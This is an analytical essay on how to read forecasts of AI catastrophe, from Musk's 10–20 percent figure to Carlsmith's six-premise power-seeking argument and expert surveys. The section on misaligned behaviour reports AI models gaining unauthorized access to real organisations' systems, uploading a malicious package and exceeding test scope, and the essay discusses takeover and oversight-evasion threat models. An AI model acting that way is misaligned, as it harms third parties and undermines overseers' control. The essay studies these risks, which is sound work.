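A 20 percent chance of annihilation by March 2030 is a much more alarming forecast than a 10 percent chance by March 2035, but both fit what Musk said on *Verdict*.

They are easier to compare as yearly risks. A yearly risk is the chance that something happens in a given year, provided it has not happened before. Suppose that this risk, h, is the same every year. The chance of getting through one year is then 1 − h, and the chance of getting through T years is 1 − h multiplied by itself T times. The total risk over the whole period, p, is whatever is left:

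p = 1 − (1 − h)^T

The yearly risk is h = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/T). A total risk of 10 percent over ten years gives 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05 percent a year, and 20 percent over five years gives 1 − 0.8^(1/5), or about 4.4 percent a year.

| Total risk | Spread over five years | Spread over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 2.1 percent a year | 1.05 percent a year |
| 20 percent | 4.4 percent a year | 2.2 percent a year |

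The highest yearly risk is about four times the lowest, because the probability (10 to 20 percent) and the number of years each vary by a factor of two.

A constant yearly risk is useful for comparing forecasts but poorly describes how AI might become dangerous. If it continued until 2070, the total risk would reach 38 percent at the lowest of these rates and 87 percent at the highest, and Musk has said nothing to suggest that he believes either figure. More plausibly, the risk of annihilation stays close to zero while AI is too weak to kill everyone, rises steeply around the arrival of superintelligence, and falls again if its arrival goes well.

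This affects what the figure meant when Cruz repeated it. By September 2026, about eighteen months of Musk's period had passed. If the yearly risk is constant and the original deadlines still apply, humanity's survival through those months should have lowered the 20 percent chance by 2030 to about 14 percent, and the 10 percent chance by 2035 to about 9. But if nearly all the danger comes with superintelligence, those months carried little risk, and surviving them is no reason to lower the estimate. In either case, the five to ten years should not restart each time someone repeats the number, because then the forecast period would never end.

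### If superintelligence arrives

Some people who give a p(doom) mean the chance of catastrophe overall. Others mean the chance of catastrophe if somebody builds superintelligence, which is a conditional estimate. For catastrophes that superintelligence causes, the two are related like this:

P(doom) = P(superintelligence in the window) × P(doom given superintelligence)

Carlsmith's figures show the difference. They are about AI systems that make strategic plans and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research and persuasion. That isn't quite superintelligence, but the arithmetic is the same. In 2021 he gave a 65 percent chance that such systems would be possible and affordable to build by 2070, and a chance of about 5 percent that they would cause an existential catastrophe by then. Dividing 5 percent by 0.65 gives about 8 percent on the condition that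 the systems become feasible. He could have answered either 5 or 8 without changing his mind about anything. (He later raised the overall figure to more than 10 percent.)

Two people can also arrive at the same total for different reasons. One might think superintelligence is 90 percent likely by 2035 and would have a one-in-six chance of killing everyone. Another might think it is only 30 percent likely by then but would have a 50 percent chance of killing everyone. Both estimates come to 15 percent, but if superintelligence arrived, the first person's would rise to about 17 percent and the second's to 50 percent.

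Musk is more like the first of them. The two outcomes he described on *Verdict*, extreme prosperity and annihilation by killer robots, both seem to require very advanced AI. His odds for them leave at most 10 percent for everything else, including a collapse that some people survive, a dictatorship, prosperity for only a few, and a stall in AI progress. His overall estimate must therefore be nearly the same as his conditional one. A listener who is less sure that superintelligence will arrive by 2035 could accept Musk's view of how dangerous it would be and still reach a much lower total.

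The formula leaves out catastrophes that don't need superintelligence, such as a pandemic that terrorists start with the help of a weaker model. A complete estimate would add the chance that superintelligence doesn't arrive, multiplied by the chance of doom in that case. People seldom give the parts separately. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits the number into four components and reports no known expert estimates of any of them.

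### What 15 percent means

Spectator columnist Damian Reilly thought Cruz should have asked how Musk could assign a probability at all, since nobody can second-guess an AI more intelligent than all of humanity. The question is reasonable, because there are no past extinctions by AI to count in the way an insurer counts house fires. Musk's figure is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly a person believes something will happen.

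Philosophers have traditionally explained such numbers through bets. Someone whose subjective probability for an event is 15 percent, the middle of Musk's range, thinks $15 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. They would gladly buy the ticket for less or sell it for more. In betting odds, 15 percent is 17 to 3 against, and Musk's range runs from 9 to 1 against (10 percent) to 4 to 1 against (20 percent).

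Bets can also show that a person's beliefs are inconsistent, though consistent beliefs can still be wrong. Someone who spends $20 on a ticket that pays $100 if an event happens, and $90 on a ticket that pays $100 if it doesn't, will lose $10 either way.

That is why forecasters also care about calibration, which means that the things they call 15 percent likely happen about 15 percent of the time. Weather forecasters can check this because they make hundreds of such forecasts and can see whether it rained. A single event can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. If something they called 15 percent likely happens, it may just be one of the 15 in 100, and if it doesn't, that was the likelier result anyway.

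Suppose one person puts the chance that AI annihilates humanity by 2035 at 15 percent, and another puts it at 1 percent. If humanity survives, the first person gave that outcome an 85 percent chance and the second gave it 99 percent, so the result favours the optimist only slightly, by 99 to 85. It would take about twenty independent forecasts like this, all ending well, to favour the optimist by 20 to 1. Annihilation would be much stronger evidence, favouring the pessimist by 15 to 1, but nobody would be alive to use it.

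An ordinary bet on extinction doesn't show what people believe either, because a ticket that pays $100 when everyone is dead is worth nothing to anybody. The obvious fix is for the optimist to pay the pessimist $100 now, and for the pessimist to repay a larger sum in 2035 if people are still around. Ignoring interest, a pessimist who puts the chance of extinction by then at 15 percent would break even by repaying about $118.

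But the terms of a bet would also depend on whether the optimist trusts the pessimist to pay, and on how much the pessimist wants to spend in what might be humanity's last decade. Musk would be a particularly bad person to bet with, because he expects money not to matter by 2036 and so could promise any sum without worrying about paying it.

People could settle a bet on loss of control, since some of them would still be alive. But they would first have to agree on what counts as loss of control, and Carlsmith warns that even the claims in his own argument are too imprecise for a prediction market.

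Some people would rather not use a number. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) describes deep uncertainty that nobody can reduce to a probability, often called Knightian after the economist Frank Knight. The future of AI may well be uncertain in this way, because it depends on surprises that nobody has thought of and on how they interact. Carlsmith has some sympathy with this view but thinks people can do better than "brute agnosticism". Their actions will often amount to bets about the future even if they never state the odds, and a number is easier to disagree with than a phrase like "significant risk".

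Carlsmith seems right about that, as long as nobody mistakes the number for a measurement. Axios quoted Hinton, from whom Musk took the range, as telling CNN that anyone who estimates probabilities like that is "really just making a wild guess".

### What a range adds

A person's subjective probability also need not be a single number. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) describes a version of this idea by the philosopher James Joyce, in which a family of probability functions represents one person's beliefs. The family is like a committee whose members each have a precise opinion, in this case anywhere from 10 to 20 percent. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) and other technical work call the ends of the range lower and upper probabilities.

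The difference affects how the committee chooses. Under a rule called interval dominance, it prefers one option only if the lowest value any member expects from it is higher than the highest value any member expects from the alternative. A ticket that pays $100 if the event happens is worth between $10 and $20 to the members. They would take the ticket over $9 in cash and would take $21 over the ticket, but they can't rank the ticket against $16 under this rule. Someone with a precise probability of 15 percent would take the $16. The range therefore shows how unsure the person is about the odds, which the point estimate leaves out.

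Each member of the committee updates separately on new evidence. Suppose researchers find evidence that is twice as likely to appear if AI is going to destroy humanity as if it isn't. The member at 10 percent moves to about 18 percent, and the member at 20 percent moves to about 33. Both probabilities are now higher, and the gap between them has grown from 10 percentage points to about 15.

Musk's range probably isn't a considered statement of this sort. Carlsmith described his uncertainty in much more detail. He wrote that his central estimate moved between about 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he was thinking about. When he put low and high values into each step of his argument, the answer ranged from about 1 percent to about 40. Musk has published no steps to vary, so his much narrower range doesn't show that he knows the risk more precisely.

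## How an estimate of 10 to 20 percent can be reached step by step

Musk has never explained how he got to 10 to 20 percent, but other people have explained their own estimates. The usual method is to split the catastrophe into steps that all have to happen, estimate how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities. Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, did this in 2021. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) still treats his version as a leading formulation of the argument.

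### The six premises

The argument concerns AI systems that plan strategically and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, which Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). His premises are that by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but look attractive enough to use anyway.
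4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in this way and do more than $1 trillion of damage between them.
5. The problem will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

The chain leads to permanent disempowerment, which could happen without anyone dying. The table shows the product of his original values, then the product of modestly higher values included only as an illustration.

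| Premise | Carlsmith's value, 2021 | Running total | Higher value | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 52% | 85% | 68% |
| 3. Alignment is much harder | 40% | 20.8% | 50% | 34% |
| 4. Very damaging power-seeking | 65% | 13.5% | 70% | 23.8% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 50% | 11.9% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 95% | 11.3% |

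Carlsmith set the second value at 80 percent, rather than higher, because collections of narrow systems, none of which plans anything, might do most of the useful work. He found the third value hardest to think about. Developers choose models by how they behave in training, without directly controlling or understanding their goals, so he expected perfect alignment to be very difficult. But a system only has to behave acceptably in the situations it meets, and training hard against visible power-seeking might do much to achieve that.

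The fourth and fifth values reflect some confidence that people can react. He expected quite a few smaller accidents before one that caused around $1 trillion in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Even that much damage would fall far short of ending human power.

In May 2022 he added a note raising the total to more than 10 percent, without giving new values for the premises. The higher values in the table reach that level with small changes. None rises by more than 15 percentage points and the last stays the same, yet the total more than doubles. Because the values are multiplied, the total depends on the proportional change in each one. Going from 40 to 50 percent, as the table does twice, adds a quarter to the total, while going from 80 to 85 percent adds only about 6 percent. Values of 90, 90, 60, 75, 60 and 95 percent would give 21 percent, just above the top of Musk's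 range.

The same premises can just as easily give smaller numbers. Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, filled them in without looking at Carlsmith's values and got 3 percent, then raised it to about 4 because he thought he had set the fourth premise too low. He was more optimistic than Carlsmith, mainly about remedies. Anyone who already feels that the answer should be 15 percent can find six sensible-looking inputs that produce it, so the multiplication shows what a person has to believe to hold Musk's figure but can't confirm it.

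### Capability and incentives

The first premise looks much more likely to be true than it did in 2021. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and this was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put it at up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

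The exact time horizons are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, that is a little over four months of progress, which hardly matters to a forecast about the next ten years.

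The choice of tasks matters more. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Seizing power from humanity would presumably take a lot of judgment, and there would be no answer key. But the first premise requires AI to be better than people only at some set of tasks that bring power, and it allows until 2070 for this to happen.

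Experienced forecasters have had trouble keeping up with AI progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, a new model reached about 12 hours (with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours), up from five. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecasts for software already felt much too conservative. The 27 hours measured in November is close to the January guess, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

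Whether AI speeds up AI research matters a great deal for a forecast of ten years rather than fifty. METR examined this at Anthropic in October 2026 and estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) shortened their forecasts in response in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expect that in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, a company would rather have AI alone do its research than the best human team working without AI.

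Outsiders can't check the estimate behind this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Still, a person would need an unusual theory of where AI is heading to stay at 65 percent for 2070.

The second premise needs less argument, because companies already sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. If the first two premises are certain and the other four keep their 2021 values, the total is 9.9 percent. This is probably the simplest route to the bottom of Musk's range, since it requires no extra pessimism about alignment.

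The 40 percent for the third premise may even be too low. When Carlsmith chose it, he noted that fifty years is a long time to make progress on controlling what AI systems aim for. If APS systems arrive within a few years, researchers won't have most of that time.

### Misaligned behaviour and oversight

There were few real accidents to learn from in 2021, but several by the end of 2026, mostly from cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of real outside organisations. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left the models connected. The models also lacked the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on released models. One uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public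 library of software for the programming language Python.

Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, blames the setup and stresses that no model had decided to break out. That account holds for how the models got online, but it doesn't excuse everything they did there. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide what they were doing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published nine days earlier, had named two alignment problems behind the incidents reported by then: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for a narrow task.

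A separate incident is harder to explain by a false belief about the internet. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

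The main evidence on the other side is that this seems to happen rarely. After discovering the fourth of its own incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four cases but nothing else as severe. One weakness of the search is that it relied partly on Claude to detect its own misbehaviour, since Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a first filter had flagged. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had also missed the fourth incident. But if problems this severe were widespread, the larger search would probably have found more than four cases.

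As far as anyone can tell, the models were trying to finish a test, not to harm humanity. Their behavior still fits the reasoning behind the third and fourth premises. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* explains that both premises rely on the idea that power is useful for many different goals. Access to somebody else's computers is a small amount of power, and it is useful for passing a hacking test. The damage, however, was far below $1 trillion.

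The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reached a similarly mixed verdict about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio listed three conditions that researchers have long thought could lead to loss of control: an AI system with the wrong goal, enough ability to act on it, and surroundings that don't prevent it. All three had come together in a real system. The panel did not predict severe loss of control, but it refused to treat uncertainty about that outcome as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

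Carlsmith's 40 percent for the third premise also relied on oversight. He expected ordinary tests to reveal many problems before deployment and developers to watch for deception. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives less reason to rely on this oversight. It reports that several of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening, and the institute's technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated. Weaker monitoring makes a misaligned model more likely to pass its tests, though it doesn't cause the misalignment.

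The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says, according to Axios, that today's systems aren't capable of causing humanity to lose control. For that, AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down. This is a good reason to put the risk for this month close to zero. But it is little help in estimating the risk for 2035, because if the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, models will be able to complete tasks about ten times as long after a year.

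Accidents can also make later disasters less likely. Carlsmith points out that nuclear accidents led countries to build fewer reactors, and that people have largely avoided human cloning. The 2026 incidents have had some similar effect. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic tightened its security. But such corrections may not keep up if AI research is increasingly automated, because people would have less time to learn from one failure before the next model arrives.

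The evidence from 2025 and 2026 makes the first two premises much more likely and the third somewhat more likely. It has much less bearing on the fourth and fifth, which concern disasters far larger than anything that has happened.

### From disempowerment by 2070 to extinction within ten years

Musk gave his odds for robots annihilating humanity in five to ten years. To turn Carlsmith's result into a forecast like that, two more factors are necessary:

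P(extinction within ten years) = P(disempowerment by 2070) × P(it happens within ten years, if it happens by 2070) × P(everyone also dies within those ten years, if it does)

The sixth premise is not needed, since extinction is an existential catastrophe by definition. Without it, the 2021 values give 5.4 percent. If the risk were spread evenly over the 49 years from 2021 to 2070, about a fifth of it, or 1.1 percent, would fall in any ten-year period. If half of such takeovers killed everyone in time, the chance of extinction would be roughly half a percent.

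An even spread is a poor assumption for someone who expects superintelligence around 2030. Such a person might take the higher values, which give an 11.9 percent chance of disempowerment, and put 80 percent of it within the next ten years. If the chance that everyone then dies stays at one half, the result is 4.8 percent, less than half the bottom of Musk's range. With the same two factors, reaching 10 percent requires a 25 percent chance of disempowerment by 2070, and reaching 20 percent requires a 50 percent chance. Taken literally, Musk's figure is therefore much more pessimistic than a 10 percent chance of existential catastrophe by 2070, even though the numbers look alike.

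The "half" is an invented figure for the step that people know least about. Killing every human being is hard. A weapon that kills most of humanity could easily miss some people on remote islands or in Antarctic research stations. Developing better weapons might take laboratories, workers and slow physical experiments. Infrastructure is also designed for human operators, so an AI system that killed them too early might lose its electricity supply.

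But Carlsmith lists some advantages an AI system would have. It wouldn't catch a disease it released, could keep copies of itself in many places, and might have no "return address" for a nuclear power to retaliate against. It also wouldn't have to hunt people down if it destroyed what they need to live, such as food, water and a habitable climate, either on purpose or through indifference to the effects of its own projects.

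An AI system that had permanently taken power would also be in no hurry to kill everyone. The difficulty of doing so is therefore a strong reason to lower an estimate of extinction within ten years, but it barely affects an estimate of disempowerment. Such a system might also have no reason to kill anyone, or its developers might have trained out the willingness to harm people directly but failed to remove subtler kinds of power-seeking.

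Musk puts the chance of losing control of AI above 50 percent, which suggests a much shorter calculation. If AI could annihilate humanity only after people lost control of it, his 10 to 20 percent implies that it would do so in fewer than 40 percent of the cases in which it took over. For example, a 75 percent chance of losing control and a 20 percent chance of annihilation after that would give 15 percent, the middle of his range. There is no sign that he has done this calculation, but it matches how he talks, since he expects AI to end up in charge and usually to treat people well.

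### Does a long chain give too low an answer?

Many of Carlsmith's early readers focused more on his method than on his subject. When he posted *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter objected that a 5 percent chance of disaster means being 95 percent sure there won't be one, which "seems like an awful lot of confidence". The commenter suspected the multiple-stage fallacy, in which people are reluctant to call any single premise almost certain, so every extra premise lowers the final estimate. Six premises at 80 percent each give 26 percent, while ten give 11 percent, and a writer can get from six to ten just by describing the same events in more detail.

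Carlsmith answered that using too few premises is also risky because it hides how many things have to go wrong. To check whether the number of premises had affected his estimate, he restated the argument with three, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. This is only a weak check, as he more or less admits, because he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises.

Another forum commenter defended the method from experience, saying that good forecasters of world events often break questions down like this. People tend to overestimate the chance that something dramatic will happen, and asking what else would have to follow lowers their estimates. But the longest chain this commenter remembered using had four steps.

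Whether the steps lead to catastrophe or to safety can matter as much as how many there are. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters who shortened their timelines in November 2026, complained in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that Carlsmith framed the problem as avoiding a catastrophe, when he could have framed it as reaching a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Suppose that reaching such a state requires four achievements, such as solving alignment and getting every major developer to use the solution, and that each is 80 percent likely if the earlier ones succeed. The chance of safety is then 41 percent, and the chance of failure is 59 percent. Not every failure would be a catastrophe, but someone who estimates the risk this way will probably get a higher number.

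Both ways of breaking the question into steps bias the estimate. Listing what must go wrong for AI to destroy humanity pushes the estimate down, and listing what must go right for humanity to survive pushes it up. A careful forecaster would try both and worry if the answers were far apart.

### Premises that depend on each other

Carlsmith can multiply his probabilities without assuming they are independent, because each one after the first is conditional on the earlier premises being true. For example, the 65 percent for very damaging power-seeking applies to a world in which alignment has turned out to be much harder than building something that merely looks safe.

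In practice, that world is hard to imagine properly. Suppose there are two equally likely possibilities. In the first, power is useful for nearly every goal that an AI system might have, and the third and fourth premises have chances of 60 and 90 percent. In the second, power is much less useful, and the chances are 20 and 40 percent. The averages are 40 and 65 percent, the same as Carlsmith's values, and multiplying them gives 26 percent. But the chance that both premises hold is 54 percent in the first case and 8 percent in the second, which averages to 31 percent.

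The correct conditional value for the fourth premise would be about 78 percent, because learning that alignment is hard makes the first world more likely. This correction raises the original total from 5.1 to 6.1 percent. Carlsmith acknowledges that people may underestimate connections like this. Doing so does bias the total, but in this example the effect is much smaller than that of changing one's mind about a premise or two.

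He also has two reasons to think his estimate might be too high. Predictions this specific usually turn out wrong, often in ways nobody discussed beforehand. And most of the people he talks to about AI risk are friends and colleagues who are already worried about it.

### Disasters outside the chain

The product covers only disasters that follow all six steps, even if every step is right. For instance, an AI system that never looked attractive to use could still seek power, or somebody could build one out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. In the forum discussion he said he didn't think they made up more than about half of the risk, so including them could at most about double his 5 percent.

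That still leaves out catastrophes in which misaligned AI isn't seeking power, and those in which people use an obedient AI system to do something terrible. Musk's figure may include both. Suppose someone accepts the 11.3 percent from the higher values and also sees a separate 5 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from the deliberate use of AI. If the two risks are independent, the chance of avoiding both is 0.887 × 0.95, or about 84 percent. The total risk is then about 16 percent, which is within Musk's range, but it is the risk of any existential catastrophe by 2070, not of human extinction by 2035.

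## How the figure compares with other estimates, and how reliable any of them are

Prominent people in AI have given estimates from almost zero to almost 100 percent. Musk's range looks unremarkable among them, but the people in the table were often talking about different outcomes, and only four of them said how many years their estimate covered.

| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Years | Where and when |
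|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind | "Not zero" | AI wipes out humanity | None | Fortune, August 2026 |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | Under 0.01% | "Doom" | None | Number apparently supplied by others |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Extinction | None | Press report, 2026 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10 to 20% | Extinction | 30 | BBC radio, December 2024 |
| Elon Musk | 10 to 20% | Killer robots annihilate humanity | 5 to 10 | Cruz's podcast, March 2025 |
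| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | It "turns out catastrophic" | None | Interview, 2023 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10 to 25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilization | None | Podcast, 2023 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | Axios event, September 2025 |
| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | Extinction | None | Interview, 2026 |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70%, if nobody regulates or slows AI | Extinction | 3 | Press report, September 2026 |
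| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% or more | AI destroys civilization | 100 | Lex Fridman's podcast, 2024 |

Hinton and Musk both gave a range of 10 to 20 percent, but Hinton's covers thirty years and Musk's covers five to ten. If the risk is the same every year, Hinton's range works out to between 0.35 and 0.74 percent a year. Musk's works out to between 1.05 and 4.4 percent, which is three times as high at the low end and about six times as high at the high end.

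*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei as giving a 10 to 25 percent chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", a description that covers more than extinction. His later estimate of 25 percent is even vaguer. Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, explains in brackets that Amodei meant "our existence", but his own words could also describe a terrible war or a permanent dictatorship.

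LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists his estimate as under 0.01 percent, but he probably never calculated that number, and somebody seems to have converted a comparison he made into a percentage. Axios quotes him as saying that any guess is a wild one, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". A person who thought nuclear war was 10 percent likely this century could say that and still put the risk from AI at 1 percent, a hundred times the listed figure.

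At the other end, *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists an estimate of 99.9 percent for Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that nobody can control superintelligence, while Axios lists 99.99 percent. The second figure leaves humanity a tenth of the chance of survival that the first does, but it is hard to imagine what evidence could favor one over the other.

Lists like these also include only one number for people who have given several. *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, at 46 percent. That number comes from a 2023 post, where it was his estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. In the same post, he gave 22 percent for an AI takeover and 20 percent for most people dying within those ten years. After Coxon's resignation, he gave no number but saw "meaningful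 risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

Other researchers gave estimates that month. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes Irving's and Williams's, which are far higher than Hubinger's "more than 10 percent". Irving has worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Williams's 70 percent depends on nobody regulating AI or coordinating a slowdown, so it is partly an argument for regulation and a slowdown. The Jerusalem Post reported in *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* that Nanda called his own 10 percent "ridiculously high".

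People who post their odds of extinction during a week of headlines about it are not a random sample of AI researchers. Surveys and panels are better evidence of what AI researchers think, although they also have selection problems.

### Surveys and panels since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions) through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years.

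The answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves by 2030. In the slow scenario AI is merely a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians for the experts:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
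| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Musk expects rapid progress, so the lower row is the fairer comparison. He put the chance of AI killing everyone at 10 to 20 percent, and his five-to-ten-year period ends between 2030 and 2035. The median expert put the chance of a much milder catastrophe, one that kills more than 10 percent of humanity, at 1 percent by 2030 and 5 percent by 2050. That estimate reaches the bottom of Musk's range only by 2100.

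The Institute says rapid progress raises the risk roughly fivefold. That is right for the risk by 2050 and by 2100, but the risk by 2030 rises more than twelvefold, from a tiny base. Each figure applies only if its scenario happens. Someone who thought the two scenarios equally likely, and ignored everything in between, would put the risk by 2100 at 6 percent.

For smaller disasters, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70 percent and the public 35 percent. Some panellists thought that warning events would lead to protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Carlsmith built much the same hope into his fourth and fifth premises.

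As of March 2026, the mean estimate on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, was a 5 percent chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100. About 3 percentage points of that came from AI, according to *The Economics of p(doom)*. The paper also cites Toby Ord's 2020 estimate of one in six, including about 10 percentage points from AI. It describes Ord's figure as the chance of extinction, though he was counting all existential catastrophes, not only extinction.

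A University College London survey asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Few mentioned existential risk, according to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. But answers to an open question like this reflect what comes to mind first, so researchers who didn't mention existential risk may still worry about it. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry most about fake videos, which are already here.

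*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports estimates from 241 language models, each averaged over five runs. The median estimate for extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment was 10.0 percent. The middle 90 percent of estimates ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent, a far narrower spread than among human experts.

This agreement is weak evidence for the number. Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, in which people repeatedly quote estimates like Hinton's and Musk's. The 241 answers are therefore far from independent, and may largely be an average of what people have already written.

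### How wording changed the answers of 2,778 researchers

The most widely quoted survey is older. In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, emailed people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals the year before and offered each of them $50 to take part. Of the 18,459 with working email addresses, 2,778 (15 percent) did. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the final version of their paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in October 2025.

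Nearly everyone answered a general question about the long-run effects of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than humans. They divided 100 percent among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each person then got one of three more direct questions, chosen at random.

| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
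|---|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" outcome, if such AI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Human inability to control AI causing the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

The median is the middle answer, while a minority of very high answers can raise the mean a lot. So one journalist can truthfully report that AI researchers put the risk at 5 percent, and another that they put it at 16 or 19 percent. Only the means comfortably reach Musk's range, and they cover disempowerment as well as extinction, mostly with no deadline.

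The last row is higher than the second. It should be lower, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe. Since the groups were random, the wording probably made a particular disaster easier to picture. People do the same thing when they judge a flood caused by an earthquake to be more likely than any flood at all.

Answers to other questions in the survey shifted much more with the framing. Respondents gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better than humans by 2047, but every *occupation* only by 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so one would expect the dates to be close. Grace and colleagues do not know why they are so far apart. They also mention an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked.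 Seeing examples of very unlikely events made people give much lower answers.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a different complaint from some AI researchers, who thought the results leaned towards alarm. They noted that AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy and other organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement with a long-standing interest in AI catastrophe. The funding is a fair reason to examine the method closely. But worried people are unlikely to have been heavily overrepresented in the survey, because the invitations described the subject only vaguely, and only about 10 percent of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impact of smarter-than-human AI.

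A bigger problem is that the researchers' answers responded so little to events. The median probability they gave for an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, conducted before and after ChatGPT's release, the expected arrival of AI that outperforms humans at every task moved thirteen years closer, yet the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 to 9 percent. Perhaps researchers found the new models reassuring, or perhaps many people write "5 percent" when they think something is unlikely but can't rule it out.

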